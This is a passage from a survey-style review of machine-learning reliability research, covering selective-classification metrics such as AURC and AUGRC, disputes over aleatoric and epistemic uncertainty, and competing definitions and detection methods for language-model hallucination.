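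A classifier's softmax output is trained to estimate how likely each label is, and many out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods improve on it by using other information. Xia and Bouganis therefore kept softmax and added a second score that matters mainly when it is unusually low. The combination consistently matched or beat softmax alone on the joint task of detecting both misclassifications and OOD inputs. They named this task "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data", although an earlier group had called it "unknown detection".

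### An objection to AURC

The recommended measure, AURC, was soon criticized, partly by people who had recommended it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. With ten answers ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to AURC, while moving one from last place to second-last adds only 0.011.

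As a result, a classifier can score better on AURC despite being less accurate and worse at ranking its answers by confidence. Suppose classifier C makes two errors in ten answers, one with the highest confidence and one with the lowest. Classifier D makes three, on the answers with the fourth, fifth and sixth highest confidence. C is more accurate (80% against 70%) and ranks its answers better (an AUROC of 0.50 against 0.43). But D has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.259 against C's 0.303.

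Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors kept by the number of *all* inputs instead of the number of answers kept. The average over all thresholds is then the *AUGRC* (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), which depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Lower is again better. C scores 0.100 and D 0.165, so the better classifier wins. A still beats B, at 0.025 against 0.065.

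The flaw affects real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, one method got a better AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The cause was a few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When Traub and colleagues re-ranked the thirteen scores in FD-Shifts by AUGRC, the top three changed on five of the six datasets.

There is a case for keeping the heavier penalty, though. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC because it emphasises confident errors, which stay among the accepted answers however strict the threshold. The choice made little difference in that study, where the rankings by excess AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91.

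### Has anything beaten softmax since?

Some newer methods have outperformed softmax, usually by adding to it or by training a better classifier. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports the broadest test, comparing its method, CANARY, with 19 others, including many from OOD detection. CANARY measures how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class and combines that with softmax. It matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on images that showed known classes but were corrupted or otherwise unlike the training images. The gains were small where softmax was already good. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on one network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on a weaker one.

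Their results also strengthen the 2022 finding. On three networks chosen to range from weak to strong softmax performance, softmax ranked second or third of the twenty methods by AUGRC, so its good result there does not depend on the flaws of AURC. Several detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs did worse than random guessing on one network. Shin and Kim's main measure is excess AURC, which they attribute to the FD-Shifts protocol, although Jaeger and colleagues had advised against that measure. Using it does no harm here because none of the methods retrains the classifier, so the same amount is subtracted from each method's score.

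Improving the classifier helps too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that a different training method and ensembles of several networks improved rankings on CIFAR-100, but rescaling the confidences did not. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, combined several training techniques into a method called SURE+. With softmax still the only score, it cut AURC from 202 to 173 (again multiplied by 1,000) on CIFAR-100 images mixed with images from similar new classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose from 77% to 82%, so part of the gain came from making fewer errors.

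Attempts to replace softmax have fared worse. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction that survives small changes to the image is more likely to be right. Over 201 evaluations on clean images, this consistency score detected errors less well than softmax in every family of models, and with one family it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. It did help when confidence was misleading because an attacker had altered the images to fool the classifier. It separated these images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found that adding a simple feature distance to two softmax-based scores lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.92 to 0.88, but tested only one network, trained once on CIFAR-10.

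### Do the fields now compare with each other?

Papers now compare methods from different fields more often than they did, at least in research on catching errors. Shin and Kim compare their method with others from several of the previously separate fields. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), on recognising actions in video, includes baselines from OOD detection and reports AURC. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does both, and also tests on the kind of shift that Jaeger and colleagues found missing.

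The studies share a baseline and a measure, but they still do not share a test. The video study evaluates only known classes, and CANARY's main tests contain no new classes. Li, Sha and colleagues say that most work still treats OOD detection and error detection as separate problems, and that the OpenOOD benchmark tests only whether a detector can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

They propose using two scores, one to reject unfamiliar inputs and another to reject doubtful answers. Under their new measures, two scores can never do worse than one, because the measures use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. Two scores still did slightly better in a fairer trial, which chose thresholds on one set of unfamiliar images and tested them on another. The pair reached 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for each score alone, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many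 right answers are kept with how few wrong ones get through.

Li, Sha and colleagues also show that testing OOD detection and error detection separately can lead researchers to choose different training methods. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at spotting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at ranking its own errors. When they combined the two kinds of input in one test, standard training did better.

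## Do researchers agree on what uncertainty is?

Researchers in predictive uncertainty, one of the four fields in that comparison, disagree about what they are measuring. Most divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) trace the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

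The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that identifies objects in photographs. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the system should ask a person. If something blocks the view, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the system should take another picture because a person couldn't identify the object either.

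However, the boundary depends on the assumptions. Someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict the result of a toss better than chance, though most people would call it pure chance. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the division makes sense only within a particular model of the situation.

### The usual formula

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that both terms were in use in machine learning by 2012 and became popular with work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017. Researchers most often calculate the two kinds of uncertainty using *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits.

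Suppose several models all fit the training data. Averaging their predictions and taking the entropy of the average gives the total uncertainty. Taking each model's entropy separately and averaging the results gives the *expected entropy*, which researchers treat as aleatoric. The remainder is the *mutual information*, which they treat as epistemic:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

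If one model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two parts to a patient's experience with several doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the doctors all say they can't make a diagnosis, and epistemic if they give confident but contradictory diagnoses.

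*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the formula in 2011 for a narrower purpose, choosing which examples to label next. They used mutual information to measure how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters. Later researchers used it to measure ignorance about a prediction.

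### Three definitions and one coin

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language models, list seven schools of thought about the two terms. Three of them define epistemic uncertainty in ways that are easy to compare:

- how much the plausible models disagree, which is what mutual information measures;
- how many models are still plausible;
- how far the input is from the training data.

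Suppose a learner wants to predict a coin toss. In one case, it has narrowed the possibilities to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails, each equally likely. In the other, it considers every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. The formula gives these values, in bits:

| Belief about the coin | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
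| Always heads or always tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every bias equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Under the disagreement definition, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum in the first case, because the two remaining models completely contradict each other. It is much lower in the second, where most of the possible biases are not far from the average of 50%. A definition that counts plausible models reverses the order. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero in the first case, where the learner has ruled out all but two models, and higher in the second, where it has ruled out none. Under the third definition, the answer depends on how much data the learner has seen about similar coins.

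Mutual information is a sensible guide to whether another toss is worthwhile, because one toss resolves all the uncertainty in the first case. The number of plausible models better describes how much the learner has already found out.

Wimmer and colleagues prefer a measure of epistemic uncertainty that peaks when every bias is equally likely, but they also want epistemic uncertainty to rise when a belief becomes more spread out around the same average. Replacing a possible bias of 30% heads with a 30% chance of "always heads" and a 70% chance of "always tails" spreads the belief out and keeps the average the same. Doing this for every bias turns the second belief in the table into the first, so by the second requirement the first should have *more* epistemic uncertainty. No measure can meet both requirements in their strict form.

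The paper says that mutual information also fails the requirement about spread, but mutual information meets it. Spreading a belief in this way leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the expected entropy, so mutual information, which is the difference between them, grows. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim. It adopts a variance-based formula to avoid mutual information's faults, but for the coin that formula gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, the same order as before.

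Researchers also disagree about how to define aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line will make errors even with unlimited data. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, one school calls these errors aleatoric because no straight line could avoid them, while another rejects that label because a curved model could. The choice of definition matters if calling the errors aleatoric leads the researcher to decide that they are not worth trying to reduce.

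Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position* (a different paper from Kirchhof's), show how the usual methods can misclassify uncertainty. They trained a group of networks on artificial data that, in one region, had almost no noise but followed a curve that was hard to learn. The networks failed to fit the curve, and the method counted their errors as noise. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low in that region, so a user would have concluded that the errors were due to chance, when a better model could have fixed them.

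### Too many concepts for two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that better definitions of the two terms won't solve the problem, because the division "fundamentally only has capacity for two concepts" and researchers need more. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the expected entropy, and the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data. These can all differ. For example, researchers may train a model on data from one source and test it on data from another, and its predictions may not match either.

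The coin example shows how two of these quantities differ. A learner that considers every bias equally likely has an expected entropy of 0.72 bits. After unlimited tosses, the remaining entropy will be 1 bit if the coin is fair and zero if it always lands heads. The 0.72 figure is correct on average over the learner's beliefs, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

Their replacement defines uncertainty in terms of a decision. A *loss function* gives how bad each action would be under each possible outcome, and uncertainty is the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. This expected loss is the variance when someone predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when someone states probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. A doctor might be only 50% sure of a diagnosis but have a cheap, harmless and effective treatment.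 The entropy is 1 bit, but the doctor will treat the patient anyway and expects almost no loss, so on this view there is hardly any uncertainty that matters.

The reducible part is the amount by which new data should lower that expected loss. Calculating it requires specifying the loss function, the learning method and the plan for collecting data. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount of new data, because an infinite amount is never available.

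This removes much of the ambiguity, but it also makes methods harder to compare, because people with different decisions to make may need different measures of uncertainty. A single ranking of methods would therefore mean less. The paper acknowledges that the loss function can also be hard to specify.

### Epistemic but not reducible

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can contradict the usual formula.

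The proof uses a simple case, a machine with a hidden switch and two buttons. A fair coin toss determined whether the switch was set to 0 or 1. The red button displays a fresh random digit, 0 or 1, each time, whatever the switch's setting. The blue button displays the setting. The learner must predict what the blue button will display, but all its training data come from the red button.

The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit. None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the switch's setting could predict the display perfectly. Under the formula, the whole bit is therefore mutual information, and so epistemic. But pressing the red button a million more times would not help the learner work out the setting, though pressing the blue button once would reveal it. A classification therefore cannot both equate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and define it as the part that vanishes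 with more training data.

Young proposes three categories instead: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The difference between the last two matters even when the training data include a few of the right examples. If one press in a thousand was on the blue button, more data would eventually help, but the learner would need roughly a thousand presses to make much progress.

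One could object that nobody takes the definition so literally and that "reducible" means reducible by *some* data. Young replies that one must then say which data, which is the point of the third category. Systems in use also apply the literal definition when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. The reply is persuasive, although a proof from one constructed case can't show how often collecting more of the same data wastes effort in practice.

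Young proves that the source of uncertainty and its reducibility are separate matters. Young does not claim to have discovered this, and credits a 2023 survey by Baan and colleagues with saying so and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen with a related argument. Others have missed the distinction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method for language models that labels uncertainty from an ambiguous question as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, and then tries to reduce it by asking the user what they meant.

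Young also tested whether disagreement among trained networks reveals this kind of uncertainty. In a version where the blue button was wrong 10% of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits, but the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end (converted from the paper's units). All eight had learned to forecast 50%, which was the best forecast, so their forecasts agreed even though the setting was still unknown.

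### What the confusion costs

The clearest evidence of a practical problem is in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). They re-implemented 19 methods, 12 of which allowed them to split uncertainty into two scores with the usual formula. If the two scores measured different things, they should often rank images differently. On ImageNet, their rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

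Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. They also found that an ordinary classifier's entropy and the Mahalanobis distance described earlier had a correlation of only 0.15. This pair is only a starting point, because they had tuned the distance-based detector on the same kind and strength of image corruption they tested it on. The detector's advantage at detecting corrupted images disappeared when they made the corruption one step stronger.

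De Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone doesn't prove failure. If both kinds of uncertainty are high for the same images, accurate scores must be correlated. The estimate of 0.45 only partly answers this objection, because it relies on another formula for splitting uncertainty. If that formula is inaccurate, the true figure could be higher.

They therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric score unchanged, while randomly changing labels should do the opposite. For a group of networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic score passed both tests. It rose as the data shrank, and its correlation with the errors caused by wrong labels was only 0.015. But the aleatoric score, which should not depend on the amount of data, had a correlation of 0.947 in absolute value with the errors caused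 by reducing it.

The results were worse for networks that de Jong and colleagues first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Each score responded strongly to the wrong kind of change, with correlations above 0.9. Mucsányi and colleagues had also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because they also found high correlations on CIFAR-10, where they had trained from scratch.

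Other results are difficult to reconcile. Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric score usually fell as they added training data, most clearly on CIFAR-10. De Jong and colleagues used the same formula on CIFAR-10 and found that the score rose. One possible reason is that De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the training data when there was less of it. A reader who saw only one of these studies would be misled about the direction of the effect.

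Even if researchers agreed on definitions of uncertainty, results on small datasets would not reliably carry over to large ones. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods on 13 tasks, and for nine of them the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

These studies show that many scores don't measure what their names suggest, but they don't show how much research time this has wasted. The amount could be large, since Jiménez and colleagues count almost 40,000 citations to the most prominent papers proposing ways to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

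### Why researchers keep the two words

Despite their criticisms, Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" quickly convey what a method is for, and ask only that authors say exactly what they mean. They counted roughly one new preprint a day in 2024 with either term in its title or abstract. Teaching material also still uses the simple picture. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, presents predictive uncertainty as the sum of model uncertainty and data uncertainty.

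The loose distinction has also led to better methods. Heiss and colleagues call it a "theoretical abstraction", but they used it to improve the probabilities that groups of classifiers produce. The usual correction makes the group's combined forecast more or less confident. Theirs has two settings, one for how confident each classifier is and one for how much the classifiers disagree. On text classification, it reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by up to 15%. It also produced lists of possible labels that were up to 20% shorter but included the right label just as often. This shows that two adjustments work better than one, but that could be true even if neither corresponds exactly to a kind of uncertainty.

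Mutual information is still useful for its original purpose of choosing training examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it selected better examples than total entropy did, although it was a worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that it succeeds because it is closer to how much a model will learn from the next example, which matters more when choosing data a little at a time.

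A system that must decide whether to ask a person or take another picture needs the right label for that particular image, but de Jong and colleagues tested only averages over whole datasets. They warn that current scores are not ready for high-stakes use without thorough testing in the setting where they will be used. Such tests are difficult because the true amount of each kind of uncertainty is rarely known. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a new benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues that uses partly artificial data so that these amounts are known.

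## Do papers on hallucination study the same failure?

Papers disagree on whether a hallucination must be false or merely unsupported by a given text, and on whether the model must state it with confidence. Researchers often use a language model's uncertainty to find its hallucinations, but the meaning of "uncertainty" is also disputed.

### How the word changed

"Hallucination" had a positive meaning in its early use in AI. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the term to computer vision in 2000, when "hallucinating" meant adding plausible pixels to a low-resolution image to make it more useful. Vision researchers later used the word for a fault, such as detecting objects that weren't in the picture.

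By 2017, researchers had noticed that translation programs sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, credit a 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues with introducing the term "hallucination" for this failure. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied the term to anything in a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if it is true. They came to distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the document, from *extrinsic* ones, which can't be checked against it. If an article says a company missed its sales forecast, a summary that says the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination, while a summary that adds the company's founding year contains an extrinsic one.

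Ziwei Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which it called the most inclusive and standard definition. It justified borrowing the term from psychology on the grounds that a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text similarly reads as if it had a real basis.

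That definition is hard to apply to chatbots. A question such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" comes without a source text, so the answer can't be checked for faithfulness to one. Researchers increasingly used "hallucination" for factual errors, judged against the world. Some have since narrowed it to errors stated with confidence, because readers get no warning of them. Others have widened it to cover inappropriate actions by *agents*, programs that carry out tasks over many steps.

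Researchers kept using the older meanings of "hallucination". Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual questions might not, because the reply is true.

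### Two earlier audits

Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023. Of about 3,750 records, 333 defined AI hallucination, in their own words or by citing another paper. The definitions were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Even within translation, researchers described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" or "abnormal and unrelated". A translation that leaves out half a sentence is inadequate without being irrelevant. Maleki and colleagues may have missed some definitions, because they had to search Google Scholar for exact phrases, which cut the results from 17,000 to 89.

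In a 2024 audit, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they found that definitions of hallucination drifted and that researchers' definitions differed from affected users' experience of the problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit's findings that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021 and that about 40% of respondents would rather say "fabrication".

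Some critics want to drop the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues report an objection from psychiatry that AI has no senses to misperceive with, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness. They list about ten alternatives from the literature, including "delusion", "fact fabrication" and "stochastic parroting". Adopting several of these at once would replace the jingle fallacy (treating different failures as one because they share a name) with the jangle fallacy (treating one failure as several because it has several names).

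### What 91 recent papers counted

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a more detailed audit. They took every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 in all, and sorted them by definition:

| What counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| A confident factual error | 32 | 35% |
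| Output unfaithful to a given text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, without first telling them the study's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. The sample is small, and people who cared about definitions may have been more willing to answer.

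The published coding of the 91 papers shows a similar gap. Of the 32 papers that define hallucination as confident error, only 15 treat it as distinct from uncertainty. Seven use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and ten treat all wrong answers alike. The seven don't necessarily contradict their definition, because a model can sound confident while its internal signals indicate uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' survey question covered both the uncertainty a model expresses and the uncertainty researchers estimate, which makes the respondents' near-unanimous answer harder to interpret.

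### One model, two hallucination rates

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right, 25 wrong with confidence, and 15 wrong with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1998". Its hallucination rate is 40% if every factual error counts and 25% if only confident errors do.

The definition also affects which improvements look successful. One team might train a model to hedge ten of its confident errors, while another might give it a search tool that corrects ten of the hedged ones. Only the first team would have reduced hallucinations if the term covers just confident errors, and only the second if it covers hedged errors too.

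| Version | Right | Confidently wrong | Wrong but hedged | Rate, any error | Rate, confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 25 | 15 | 40% | 25% |
| Trained to hedge | 60 | 15 | 25 | 40% | 15% |
| With search tool | 70 | 25 | 5 | 30% | 25% |

The training cut hallucinations by 40% under the narrow definition and had no effect under the broad one. The search tool had an effect only under the broad definition, where it cut hallucinations by a quarter.

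The narrow rate can also fall without the model becoming more useful. A model that hedged all 100 answers would have a hallucination rate of zero, although 40 of its answers would still be wrong and readers could not tell which. Papers therefore need to report the rate together with the number of right answers the model gave without a hedge.

### Kim and colleagues' three labels

Kim and colleagues propose to define hallucination as a confident wrong response, and then to divide errors according to what happens when someone asks again:

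1. Ask the question in its original wording. If the answer is right, there is no error to label.
2. Otherwise, ask again with paraphrases that add no hints, with different instructions, and with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words.
3. If any attempt produces the right answer, the label is *semantic illusion*.
4. If no attempt does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is *expressed uncertainty*.
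5. If every answer is wrong and none is hedged, the label is *confabulation*.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The name "semantic illusion" comes from an experiment in which psychologists asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. A semantic illusion suggests that the model has the knowledge but failed to use it, so changing the prompt may be enough to fix the error. A confabulation suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it, so it probably needs outside information or more training.

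Kim and colleagues tested the labels with 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten were enough. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend using ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, and checking that the labels have stopped changing on one's own data. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured number of confabulations is an upper limit.

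However, one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases got a right answer from one model and 13% from the other. A model that guessed, with a 5% chance of being right each time, would have a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, because the share of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions levelled off as Kim and colleagues added paraphrases, whereas with pure guessing it would have kept rising.

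The labelling steps also don't match the definition, which concerns a single response, because each label covers a question across all its versions. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the steps label the question "semantic illusion", which counts as a hallucination even if the model never said anything false. If a model confidently states a falsehood but says "I don't know" to a paraphrase, and never gets the answer right, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which doesn't count. For the 100 answers above, the hallucination rate under these steps could be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how the model responds to the other prompts.

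### The re-test of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues then re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two models that are small by current standards, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the questions twice, once when the model was told only to give a short answer, and once when it was also invited to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

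The first two rows below show how the labels were distributed among questions the models failed to answer correctly. The other rows show average results for the seven uncertainty-based methods.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share, with "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
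| Errors missed, with "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The results on correction are the clearest. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they still corrected a larger share of semantic illusions.

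The result could be called circular, since a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that they gave the methods only the original wording, and that the gap also appeared for methods that don't reword anything. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the gap may still partly reflect how hard the questions are, since a model that sometimes gives the right answer unaided is probably easier to correct by any method.

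If the gap is real, researchers should try rewording a question before they add a search tool, but few seem to do this. Of the 91 papers coded, 48 studied errors that could be fully fixed only with outside knowledge or retraining, and 41 of these had not tested whether rewording would help. The figure of 41 overstates the neglect because it includes papers to which such a test doesn't apply.

The results on detection are less convincing. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing detectors respond more to expressed uncertainty than to hallucinations. But the standard deviations of the detectors' miss rates were between 21 and 34 percentage points, larger than any of the gaps between the labels.

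The labels themselves also distort this comparison. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" moved about 30% of the questions from "confabulation" to "expressed uncertainty". The detectors still saw only the original question, and the model had answered it wrongly and with confidence. By the labelling rules, about nine in ten of the questions with the label "expressed uncertainty" in the second round were of this kind. Flagging such an answer is correct if a hallucination is a confident wrong response, yet the paper treats a high score on these questions as a failure. (Whether hallucination detectors have improved over time is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

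### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had already given "confabulation" a precise but different meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They use it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the claims change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, which determines a program's random choices. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, although the instructions were identical. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception.

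Their detection method depends on this definition. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups. If five of ten answers give one form of the protein and five give the other, the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten give the same wrong form, the entropy is zero and the method detects no problem. Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method would not catch consistent mistakes.

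Kim and colleagues call a consistent mistake a confabulation. Under their definitions, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gets it right. A developer who used the 2024 method to catch "confabulations" in the 2026 sense would miss many of them. The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal, but Kim and colleagues don't cite the earlier one. It was also outside their audit of five conferences, because it appeared in *Nature*.

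They also don't cite *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which had divided errors in nearly the same way two years earlier. Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times with a neutral prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the question HK−, meaning that the model lacked the knowledge. If the model was right all six times but wrong after a change to the prompt, they labelled the question HK+. They left out the cases in between.

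Instructing the model to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and test, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the HK− errors. Kim and colleagues report much the same result for semantic illusions and confabulations, and both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and TriviaQA. To that extent, the later study, by Simhi and colleagues, duplicates the earlier one. But it also tests a simple prompt, where Kim and colleagues tested published methods, and it separates out hedged answers.

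The table compares the three schemes for a model that answered wrongly the first time and never hedges.

| What happens on asking again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Left out |
| Always right in a neutral wording, always wrong in another | Unclear | Semantic illusion | HK+ |
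| Always wrong, with different answers | Confabulation | Confabulation | HK− |
| Always wrong, with the same answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | HK− |

The entry is "unclear" because the 2024 method varies only the random seed, but a question's wording might also count as an irrelevant detail. In its own explanation, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the research group OATML describes checking whether the answer changes with the seed as a "key test" of confabulation.

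Maleki and colleagues found the word also used for any answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two technical meanings, saying that a model confabulates when it lacks knowledge and that its answers therefore vary. That describes the third row of the table but not the fourth, where a model that lacks the knowledge repeats the same mistake.

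### Does the new scheme help?

Separating hedged errors from confident ones reduces confusion, and other researchers want the same separation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which appeared a month before Kim and colleagues' paper, argued that the usual tests check only whether an answer is accurate, not whether the model expressed appropriate doubt. It introduced its own four question categories.

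The new names are less helpful, because "confabulation" now has two incompatible technical meanings and "semantic illusion" largely overlaps with HK+. Kim and colleagues could have avoided most of this confusion by describing the behaviour, for example as "wrong under every wording tested". That label is clumsy, but it describes what the researchers observed and implies nothing about the model's knowledge.

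There is also a good case for keeping "hallucination" as a broad word. Nobody can tell from a single wrong answer whether the model would have got it right if asked differently, so someone reporting a chatbot's invented court case needs a word that doesn't depend on the cause. A shared word also makes papers easier to find, and Kim and colleagues used it to collect their 91 papers. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group errors with different causes, but they accept that the word became popular because it points to an important phenomenon.

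Liu and colleagues keep the broad term "hallucination" but try to define it precisely. They say a model hallucinates when its output contains a claim that is false according to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or the real world. Researchers must also state which source takes precedence if two conflict. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over real-world facts, but not if those facts take precedence. Claims that nobody can evaluate count as "unknown".

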